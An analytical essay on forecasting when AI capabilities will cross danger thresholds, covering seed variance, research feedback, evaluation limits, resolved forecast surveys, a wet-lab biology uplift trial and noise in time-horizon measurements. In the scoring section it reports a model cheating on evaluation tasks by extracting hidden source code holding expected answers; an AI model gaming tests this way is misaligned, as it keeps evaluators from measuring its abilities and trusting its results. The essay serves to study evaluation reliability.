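Evidence from models trained in full is mixed. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training generally went much the same way across seeds, with a few outliers. Three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates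 Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training with three different sets of data, and the average score moved by only 0.2 points. But those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so they had little opportunity to diverge.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight random seeds, even when the training data came in the same order each time. The models were trained on 100 billion tokens, a small amount by commercial standards.

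Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so nobody knows how much they vary by seed. Zhao and colleagues found that success becomes the usual result as models grow, which suggests that chance matters little for abilities well within a frontier model's reach. Chance could matter more for abilities only just coming within reach, as a new dangerous ability would be. Average scores that are stable across seeds can still hide variation in a single rare skill. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and Ganguli and colleagues cite older work on Atari games in which reinforcement learning results varied strongly with the seed.

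Even if chance decides whether each training run produces the ability, it may have little effect on the crossing date, which depends on the first AI system to cross. In the invented example, suppose that models become large enough to cross after twelve months, that each training run then has a 60% chance of producing the ability, and that a developer starts a new run every four months. With one developer, failed runs delay the crossing by 2.7 months on average and raise the standard deviation of the crossing date from 4 months to 5.8. With three developers training at the same time, the average delay is about a week and the standard deviation is 4.1 months.

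Competition also makes a lucky early crossing more likely. If each developer's run at month eight has a 10% chance of producing the ability, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three developers will succeed. Chance in training is thus a bigger problem for someone predicting what a particular model will do than for someone predicting when any model will cross a threshold.

### When AI speeds up AI research

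The last reason for doubt is feedback. If better models help researchers to build the next ones, each doubling of the time horizon may take less time than the one before. If the first takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then

wait for n doublings = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

The table applies this to the invented example, in which the first doubling takes four months. Its last row covers the opposite possibility, that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier improvements.

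| Change from one doubling to the next | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 9.8 months | 18 months |
| 10% shorter | 10.8 months | 26 months |
| No change | 12 months | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 13.2 months | 64 months |

For the threshold three doublings away, uncertainty about feedback shifts the predicted crossing by less than the forecast's existing standard deviation of four months. For the threshold ten doublings away, the predictions range from a year and a half to more than five years. Ordinary variation in the length of doublings would give a standard deviation of only about seven months at that distance, if the doublings vary independently. A small uncertainty in the rate of change can therefore have little effect on a near forecast but be the largest source of error in a distant one.

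The developer could try to measure the change from past doublings, but the data may be too noisy. In the example, the length of each doubling has a standard deviation of about 2.3 months. With six past doublings, the standard error of the estimated change is about 0.55 months per doubling, which is larger than the initial 0.4-month change from a 10% reduction. With ten, the standard error falls to 0.25 months, which is small enough to suggest that doublings are getting shorter but too large to distinguish a 10% reduction from a 20% one reliably. Higher spending can also shorten doublings, so even a clear acceleration, such as the one evaluators measured in 2026, does not by itself establish that feedback is occurring.

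Feedback may also begin late. If AI adds little to research until it can automate most of it, even careful analysis of past doublings cannot reveal the coming change. But the formula cannot hold for long, because if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, it predicts infinitely many doublings within 20 months. Shortages of chips, slow experiments or some other limit would have to slow progress before then, and forecasters disagree about when.

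### What evaluations can and cannot predict

Developers hope to avoid some of these problems by testing models often and watching for early signs of danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this hope rests on weak assumptions. They agree that a test can prove that a model has an ability but cannot rule one out. They also agree that evaluations can help assess whether people could misuse an existing model, as long as the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out what it can do. But they argue that evaluations cannot reliably predict the abilities of the next model.

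One criticism of forecasting concerns precursors, meaning easier abilities that developers expect to appear before a dangerous one. If testers find no precursor in the current model, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat larger model before testing again. This goes wrong if the precursor and the dangerous ability are closer together than expected, because a model may acquire both between two tests. More frequent testing can reduce that risk. It does not help if the dangerous ability comes first, or if both appear together, for instance because one improvement in training causes both.

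In the invented example, a precursor one doubling below the threshold would appear about four months before the crossing. If the developer tests every two months, it might get as little as two months' notice. To give nine months' notice, a precursor would have to be at least two and a quarter doublings below the threshold, and further still to allow for the interval between tests. But the further below the threshold a precursor is, the less certain its connection with the dangerous ability.

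Barnett and Thiergart describe these limits as fundamental to testing that relies on observed behaviour. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they do not count how often precursors have failed to give warning. Howe's experiments used signs inside the model as well as behaviour, and the internal signs did give warning in small models. But Barnett and Thiergart are right that the absence of a precursor proves little unless someone has shown that the precursor reliably appears before the capability. They also connect the problem with feedback, because if AI automates its own research, abilities may improve faster than human evaluators can test them, and people who no longer take part in the research may not know which abilities to test for.

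They add that the harm from a missed forecast depends on the type of risk. If the danger is misuse, a thorough evaluation after training can still catch an unexpected ability before release, provided nobody steals the model first. If the danger is that the model itself acts against its developer, training and internal use may already be unsafe.

### Estimating how often surprises happen

The best reply to all these arguments is that planners may not need to know what a surprise will be. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster might estimate how often AI advances abruptly without predicting any particular advance. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this approach, because the outcome of a single run was hard to predict but the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

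Past records can help with such estimates, and adding information about the technologies themselves does not always improve them. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested predictions of when the best performance in various technologies would advance, with 2,393 predictions per model for the years 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model that used only four measures of past advances in each technology's best performance ranked the likely advances better than one that also used twenty indicators about the products on the market. The model with the extra indicators was also overconfident when it predicted a high chance of an advance.

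In the invented example, suppose that the developer finds three unexpected jumps in the past six years, each worth one doubling. That is one every two years on average. A jump in the next nine months would bring the crossing forward to before the safeguards are ready. If jumps arrive at random, the chance of at least one in that time is

1 − e^(−9/24) ≈ 31%.

The developer can calculate this chance without knowing what the jump will be. But with only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one jump every ten years to three every two years, which puts the chance between 7% and 67%.

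The calculation also assumes that the four-month doubling time excludes jumps. If the developer measured it over years that included them, adding a jump to the trend counts jumps twice and predicts the crossing too early. In that case, one doubling in six came from a jump and the others took 4.8 months each. A single jump would then bring the crossing to 9.6 months, less than three weeks after the safeguards are ready.

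An estimated frequency helps most when similar surprises have happened many times, the rate is fairly stable, and the planner would respond the same way to any of them. Protecting a model against theft, for example, is useful whether its unexpected ability is in biology or cyberattacks. Feedback makes the estimate less reliable because it could make surprises more frequent than they were in the past. The count of past surprises may also be incomplete because, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, some abilities remain unknown until a user happens to give the model the right input.

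Knowing how often surprises occur is much less useful when each one needs its own safeguard. Suppose the developer's jumps are equally likely to affect any of four areas of risk, and each area needs a different safeguard that takes nine months to build. The chance of a jump somewhere in that time is still 31%, but the chance in any particular area is only about 9%. The developer then has to decide whether a 9% risk justifies building each safeguard, and it cannot use the overall frequency to choose which one to build first.

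## Whether past forecasting errors repeat in the same direction

Adjusting for past errors works only if they keep roughly the same direction and size. Since late 2024, several groups have made AI predictions with fixed deadlines, and enough have resolved to test that assumption.

### The 2025 survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people took a survey by the website AI Digest on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Five of the questions were about the best scores on the benchmarks Cybench, FrontierMath, RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, with human experts' performance set at 1), SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and OSWorld (everyday computer tasks). The survey also covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve).

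The table uses the starting values, median forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI published. The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a ratio above 1 means the increase was larger than the median forecaster expected.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
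| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |

Actual gains on the five benchmarks were typically about 15% larger than forecast. The logarithms of the ratios of actual to forecast gains average 0.138, equivalent to a ratio of 1.15, but the standard error is 0.135, almost as large as the average. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying ratio runs from 0.79 to 1.67, so these forecasters may have no bias, or may tend to expect too much. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because the five results are not independent.

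A correction based on these five results would multiply every forecast gain by 1.15. This improves the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsens the other three. In a fairer test, which corrects each forecast using only the other four results, the total squared error on the logarithmic scale is 24% larger than with no correction.

If the developer in the invented example borrowed the ratio of 1.15 and progress were steady, its 12-month forecast would fall to 10.4 months. The 95% range for the ratio would put the corrected forecast anywhere from 7 to 15 months.

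### Starting points that moved

In the survey's forecasts of FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025, the direction of the error changed within weeks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, where the previous best was 2%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), this already exceeded the median forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI's comparison, that median was about 30 percentage points too low, while people who answered afterwards overreacted and their median was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was very close to the actual result largely because it mixed the two groups.

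The Cybench forecast started from an outdated score. AI Digest told respondents that the best result was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents' median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the score they were given. If they had added the same 27 points to the correct score, their median would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large. Some respondents also expected developers to withhold high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

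An update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so the starting score and the outcome come from substantially different tests. Epoch AI also revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and this revision alone raises the ratio from 1.18 to 1.35.

For SWE-bench Verified, the ratio depends on which starting score is used. The best score rose from 55% to 62% during December 2024, and OpenAI then reported 71.7% for o3, which AI Digest did not count because the model had five attempts at each problem. The ratio is 0.78 starting from 55%, 0.73 from 62% and 0.56 from 71.7%. Forecasters may also have expected too much because the test was close to its practical ceiling. All the models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median forecast for a single model.

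The average ratio for the five benchmarks is 1.19 when the starting points are the best scores at the end of 2024, excluding o3's score on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error is again about as large as the average logarithm. Neither set of starting points is right for every forecaster, because some answered before o3 and others after it.

### Who took the survey

AI Digest recruited respondents through its newsletter, its social media account and its staff's networks. Almost three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their errors are therefore a poor guide to the errors that virologists or superforecasters make.

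Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's forecasters came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. All three did well on Cybench, where most respondents' forecasts were too low. Their worst forecasts were too high, on SWE-bench Verified for one and on RE-Bench for the other two.

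Respondents could also give 80% intervals. About 81% of the benchmark intervals contained the outcome, so the survey gives no reason to widen them. However, these hundreds of intervals concern only five outcomes, and one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the 81% considerably. Only 58% of the revenue intervals contained the outcome.

### Revenue and declared risk levels

Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 6.5-fold from the figure in the survey. Part of the error again comes from an outdated starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it had grown 3.4-fold from there, it would have reached about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

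Respondents erred in the opposite direction on public concern. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models under its framework of the time.

| Risk area | Increase in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
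| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored |

If the three scored events were independent, the median probabilities imply a 12% chance that all three would happen, which is only weak evidence that forecasters were too cautious. OpenAI also replaced the framework partway through the year, in April 2025, and dropped persuasion as a category. AI Digest then expected to leave the biological question unresolved too, but the final results count it as a yes. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which required a model to meaningfully help people with basic training create a biological threat.

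### The wet-lab trial

OpenAI's risk levels reflect the company's own judgement of its models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that measured what novices could do with AI in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. In the trial, 76 of them could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use language models.

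Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. Their tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

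Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives their forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
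| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them. Superforecasters had predicted a 16% success rate with AI. If that had been the true rate, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes only about once in 280 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between forecast and result.

Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, partly because they underestimated how hard the work was without AI. It is less clear that they overestimated the relative benefit of AI. Their overall median forecasts imply that access to language models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62.

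The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose its size to give a 90% chance (the trial's power) of detecting the rise they expected in the success rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%. With the success rate they observed in the internet group, power fell to 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. The forecasters' medians imply odds about 2.7 times as high, so the trial could easily have missed the effect even if they were right.

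Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. There may also have been an elicitation gap, since 40% of that group never gave a model an image to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

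Research also shows that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science trials. Part of the error may therefore come from predicting trials in general and have little to do with AI.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Few of the panel's forecasts have fully resolved, but two about test results already look too low.

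The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from November and December 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so under the question's rules the 2026 result will be at least that high. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, so luck may explain part of the gap between forecast and result.

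The second forecast was for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This increase was almost nine tenths of the growth the median expert had predicted, measured in doublings, with more than seven months of the year left.

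The experts' longer-range forecast implies a sharp slowdown. They expected the 80% horizon to first reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2028. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months. If the horizon then doesn't reach eight hours until 2030, each later doubling takes at least 29 months. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but the gap is large, and the experts gave the later date even though the recent trend was much faster.

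Questions about real-world effects are taking longer to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had covered any restriction on access, the experts' median date would have been years too late.

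The same survey asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The actual 2026 figure will add evidence about a practical effect of AI, although losses also depend on many other things.

### Does the error follow the question or the forecaster?

One explanation for this mixed record is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its practical effects. The best support comes from biology. In the virology study described earlier, AI matched top virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected. Later in 2025, forecasters expected language models to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but the trial found no significant improvement. Similar kinds of forecasters made both predictions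 in the same year, so the difference in task is a natural explanation for the opposite errors. But many of the second group probably knew the virology result and may have overreacted to it, as some survey respondents did after o3.

Revenue is the main evidence against this explanation. It measures a practical effect, how much people will pay to use AI, and the median forecast was about half the actual figure. Forecasters were also too cautious about OpenAI's biological risk level. Among the 2025 benchmarks, they were almost exactly right on two and overestimated the result on a third.

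The other explanation is that bias is specific to one group in one year. AI Digest's respondents were close on most of the 2025 benchmarks, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted less than half the score that a model soon reached on LiveCodeBench Pro. The wet-lab forecasts also differed too much between groups for a single correction to work. To match the result with language models, a planner would have to divide the superforecasters' median by about three and the virologists' by almost eight.

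The same person can also err in opposite directions from one year to the next. Ajeya Cotra acknowledged in her Planned Obsolescence review that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she called that forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. But if Cotra's revised forecast is right, lowering her January forecast to correct for her 2025 benchmark errors would have made it less accurate.

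The second explanation fits more of the record because it allows for errors that change direction on the same kind of question. Some corrections could still be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected too little progress on AI tests in the 2022 tournament and in both recent panel forecasts. A correction for experts' forecasts of test scores therefore has more support than a general correction for all AI forecasts.

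The right correction also depends on whether the forecast is about an ability or a developer's announcement. In 2025, forecasters underestimated the risk level OpenAI would declare but overestimated the results of a laboratory trial. Someone predicting OpenAI's next declaration should not use the trial errors to correct their forecast.

### Testing a correction on new forecasts

A held-out test would help decide between these explanations. An analyst fits a correction to forecasts from one period, then scores it on forecasts from the next, which played no part in the fitting. The organisers of the 2025 survey ran another for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Like the first, it covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and it adds questions about uplift. The analyst would replace each median forecast with

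corrected forecast = start + c × (median forecast − start),

where c is the ratio from 2025. One version of the test would use 1.15 for the benchmarks and 2.27 for revenue, another would use the average of all six ratios for every question, and a third would set c to 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. The version with the smallest error on the 2026 outcomes wins. If the version with separate ratios wins clearly, the kind of question probably matters.

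The analyst should then apply the same ratios to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If bias depends on the kind of question, the correction fitted to AI Digest's respondents should also improve the panel's forecasts. If bias depends on the group, the correction should help only with new forecasts from AI Digest's respondents. If bias changes from year to year, the correction should not reliably help either group.

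A single year of results is unlikely to show whether correcting for a small bias helps. If the true ratio for benchmarks is 1.15 and the results scatter as widely as in 2025, the analyst would need about 150 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing that the correction reduces squared error. If actual gains were typically a third larger than forecast, about 35 questions would be enough. The analyst would probably have to combine several surveys to reach either number.

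The analyst should take the ratios only from the 2025 data and publish them before scoring anything, because some 2026 results are already public. The organisers told readers how the previous group had erred when they announced the 2026 survey, so respondents may already have corrected their own forecasts.

A repeat of the wet-lab trial would test forecasts of practical effects in the same way. After seeing the first result, the institute's forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In the first trial, the success rate was about a fifth of the median forecast. A planner who applied that ratio again would cut the 7% to 1.3%, even though the forecasters had already lowered their expectations because of that error.

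## How precisely noisy tests can date a threshold crossing

Even an unbiased forecaster has to start from a test result, and the same test with different tasks would have given a different result. Evaluation noise is the variation in a result that comes from the choice of tasks, repeated runs and scoring, not from the model's ability. The elicitation gap makes models look weaker than they are, but noise can move a result in either direction. Noise limits how precisely anyone can date a threshold crossing, even one that has already happened.

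### From an error in the score to an error in the date

The predicted wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. If a test overstates today's horizon by a factor of x, the forecaster counts log₂ x doublings too few, so

error in the date = doubling time × error in doublings.

If the horizon doubles every four months, overestimating it by 41%, or half a doubling, makes the forecast date two months too early, however far away the threshold is.

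According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That range spans about 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly eleven months at a four-month doubling time, or almost nineteen months at the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

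If errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. In the invented example, that is 2.8 months, almost all of the developer's slack. The example has so far treated today's horizon as exact, so its standard deviation of four months came entirely from variation in the length of doublings. Adding independent measurement error of 2.8 months raises the standard deviation to 4.9 months, and the chance that the crossing comes before the safeguards are ready from 23% to 27%.

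### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks in a test, so its measured horizon depends on a small number of long ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

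In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) describes the mix of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, or four months either way in the invented example. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had published, a difference of about three months at a four-month doubling time. Almost all of the model's improvement over its predecessor on the published tasks came from the machine learning problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change a result.

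The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers their 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

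Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. At a four-month doubling time, METR's correction would move a predicted crossing about two months later, and ErnestScribbler's would move it one and a half to two months earlier.

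### Fitting a curve and scoring the runs

In the curve that METR fits to each model's results, the probability of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised steep curves, which was a mistake. It made every curve too shallow, and for strong models a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months at a four-month doubling time. Anyone who had checked the code could have found this error, so it was correctable all along.

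Other decisions about the curve have no single right answer. The formula predicts that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only raise its scores. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. When METR used the curves to predict results on tasks left out of the fit, the most accurate curve had the same steepness for every model.

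The formula also assumes that doubling a task's length always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes but rises almost steadily outside that range. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes, so a trend that begins with GPT-4 includes the easier range and may predict that later doublings will come sooner than they do.

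Scoring can affect the estimate more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

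The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than 4.5 doublings, or over 18 months at a four-month doubling time. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't then use the judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued.

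### Random errors and choices

The table collects METR's figures and converts them at a doubling time of four months.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the crossing date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way | Mostly random |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | About 30% lower | 2 months later | Random noise with a one-sided effect |
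| March 2026 fix | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.3 months later | Mistake |
| Alternative curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months later | Choice |
| Leaving out public tasks, for Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 3 months later | Choice |
| Counting cheating as success, for GPT-5.6 Sol | From 11.3 to over 270 hours | Over 18 months earlier | Choice |

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its task groups, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore account for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how each run went. They don't account for errors in the task lengths or for the choice of scoring rule, so Sol's interval can end at 40 hours even though another way of scoring the same runs gives more than 270 hours.

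Whether to count a success achieved by cheating depends on the threshold. More data can't settle this, although it does reduce random error. A model that breaks into the test environment has shown some skill at hacking, which matters for a cyber threshold. It has not shown that it can do twenty hours of research without cheating, so the run should count as a failure for a threshold about automating AI research. A forecaster can calculate the crossing date under each defensible scoring rule and publish the results side by side. Combining them into one wide interval would hide that much of its width comes from the choice of rule.

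### How much 50 tasks can establish

The random part is easiest to see in a plain pass rate. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, this is 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. (The wet-lab trial's wide interval had a similar cause, since only nine people succeeded.)

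The error in months depends on how fast the success rate falls with task length. Suppose the developer in the invented example uses 50 tasks close in length to the model's horizon, and the success rate falls by ten percentage points each time the length doubles. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 has roughly that slope around its midpoint. An error of 7.1 points is then 0.7 doublings, or 2.8 months. If the success rate fell by 20 points per doubling, the same 50 tasks would date the crossing to within 1.4 months, because a steeper curve makes it clearer which task length the model can handle.

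Running each task several times makes a test score only slightly more precise. METR found that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of the variance in a single-run score comes from which tasks are in the test, and repeated runs don't reduce that part. Six runs per task, the number METR uses, would then cut the standard error on 50 tasks from 7.1 percentage points to 6.0, and unlimited runs would only cut it to 5.8.

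### More models on the same tasks

A trend line uses many models, which should average out some of the noise. If the developer knows the doubling time, it can carry older models' horizons forward to today and average them with the newest. But every model has attempted the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy for AI flatters all of them. Split each model's error into a part that all models share, with variance S, and a part of its own, with variance V. The average over m models then has the variance

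S + V ÷ m.

In the invented example, suppose the error shared by all models and the error specific to each model both have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The total standard deviation for a single model is then 0.7 doublings. Averaging ten models lowers it to 0.52 doublings, or 2.1 months, and averaging a hundred lowers it only to about 0.5, or two months.

A shared error matters less if the threshold is a score on the same suite. If the suite inflates both today's horizon and the horizon at the threshold by 40%, their ratio stays the same and so does the predicted wait. The error does not cancel this way when a forecaster has to judge the threshold's horizon from real work, as with OpenAI's thresholds.

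The slope of the trend is also less vulnerable to error than its level, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, since the trend covers several orders of magnitude. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date of a threshold crossing by almost five months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

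However, an error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. METR's new task suite lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Partly as a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. The same proportional change in the invented example would shorten the forecast from twelve months to nine and a half. METR considers the new suite better but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so METR could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler similarly worries that the people timed on harder tasks may have been more skilled, but could not test this without more data from METR.

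### How limited testing delays detection

Noise also affects how soon an evaluator notices a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled this with a single scale of danger from 0 to 10. Each test looks for a certain level of danger, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. A test can miss an ability that a model has but never reports one that it lacks. If tests reveal danger at a constant rate k per level, the chance that the evaluator has still missed the crossing when the model is y levels past the threshold is

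e^(−k × y).

In one illustration, models become more dangerous by one level per period, and the threshold is at level 5. An evaluator with sensitive tests notices the crossing after 0.5 periods on average. An evaluator whose tests are a quarter as sensitive has a just under 10% chance of never noticing, and otherwise takes 1.5 periods on average. If one level were one doubling in the invented example, where a doubling takes four months, those delays would be two months and six months.

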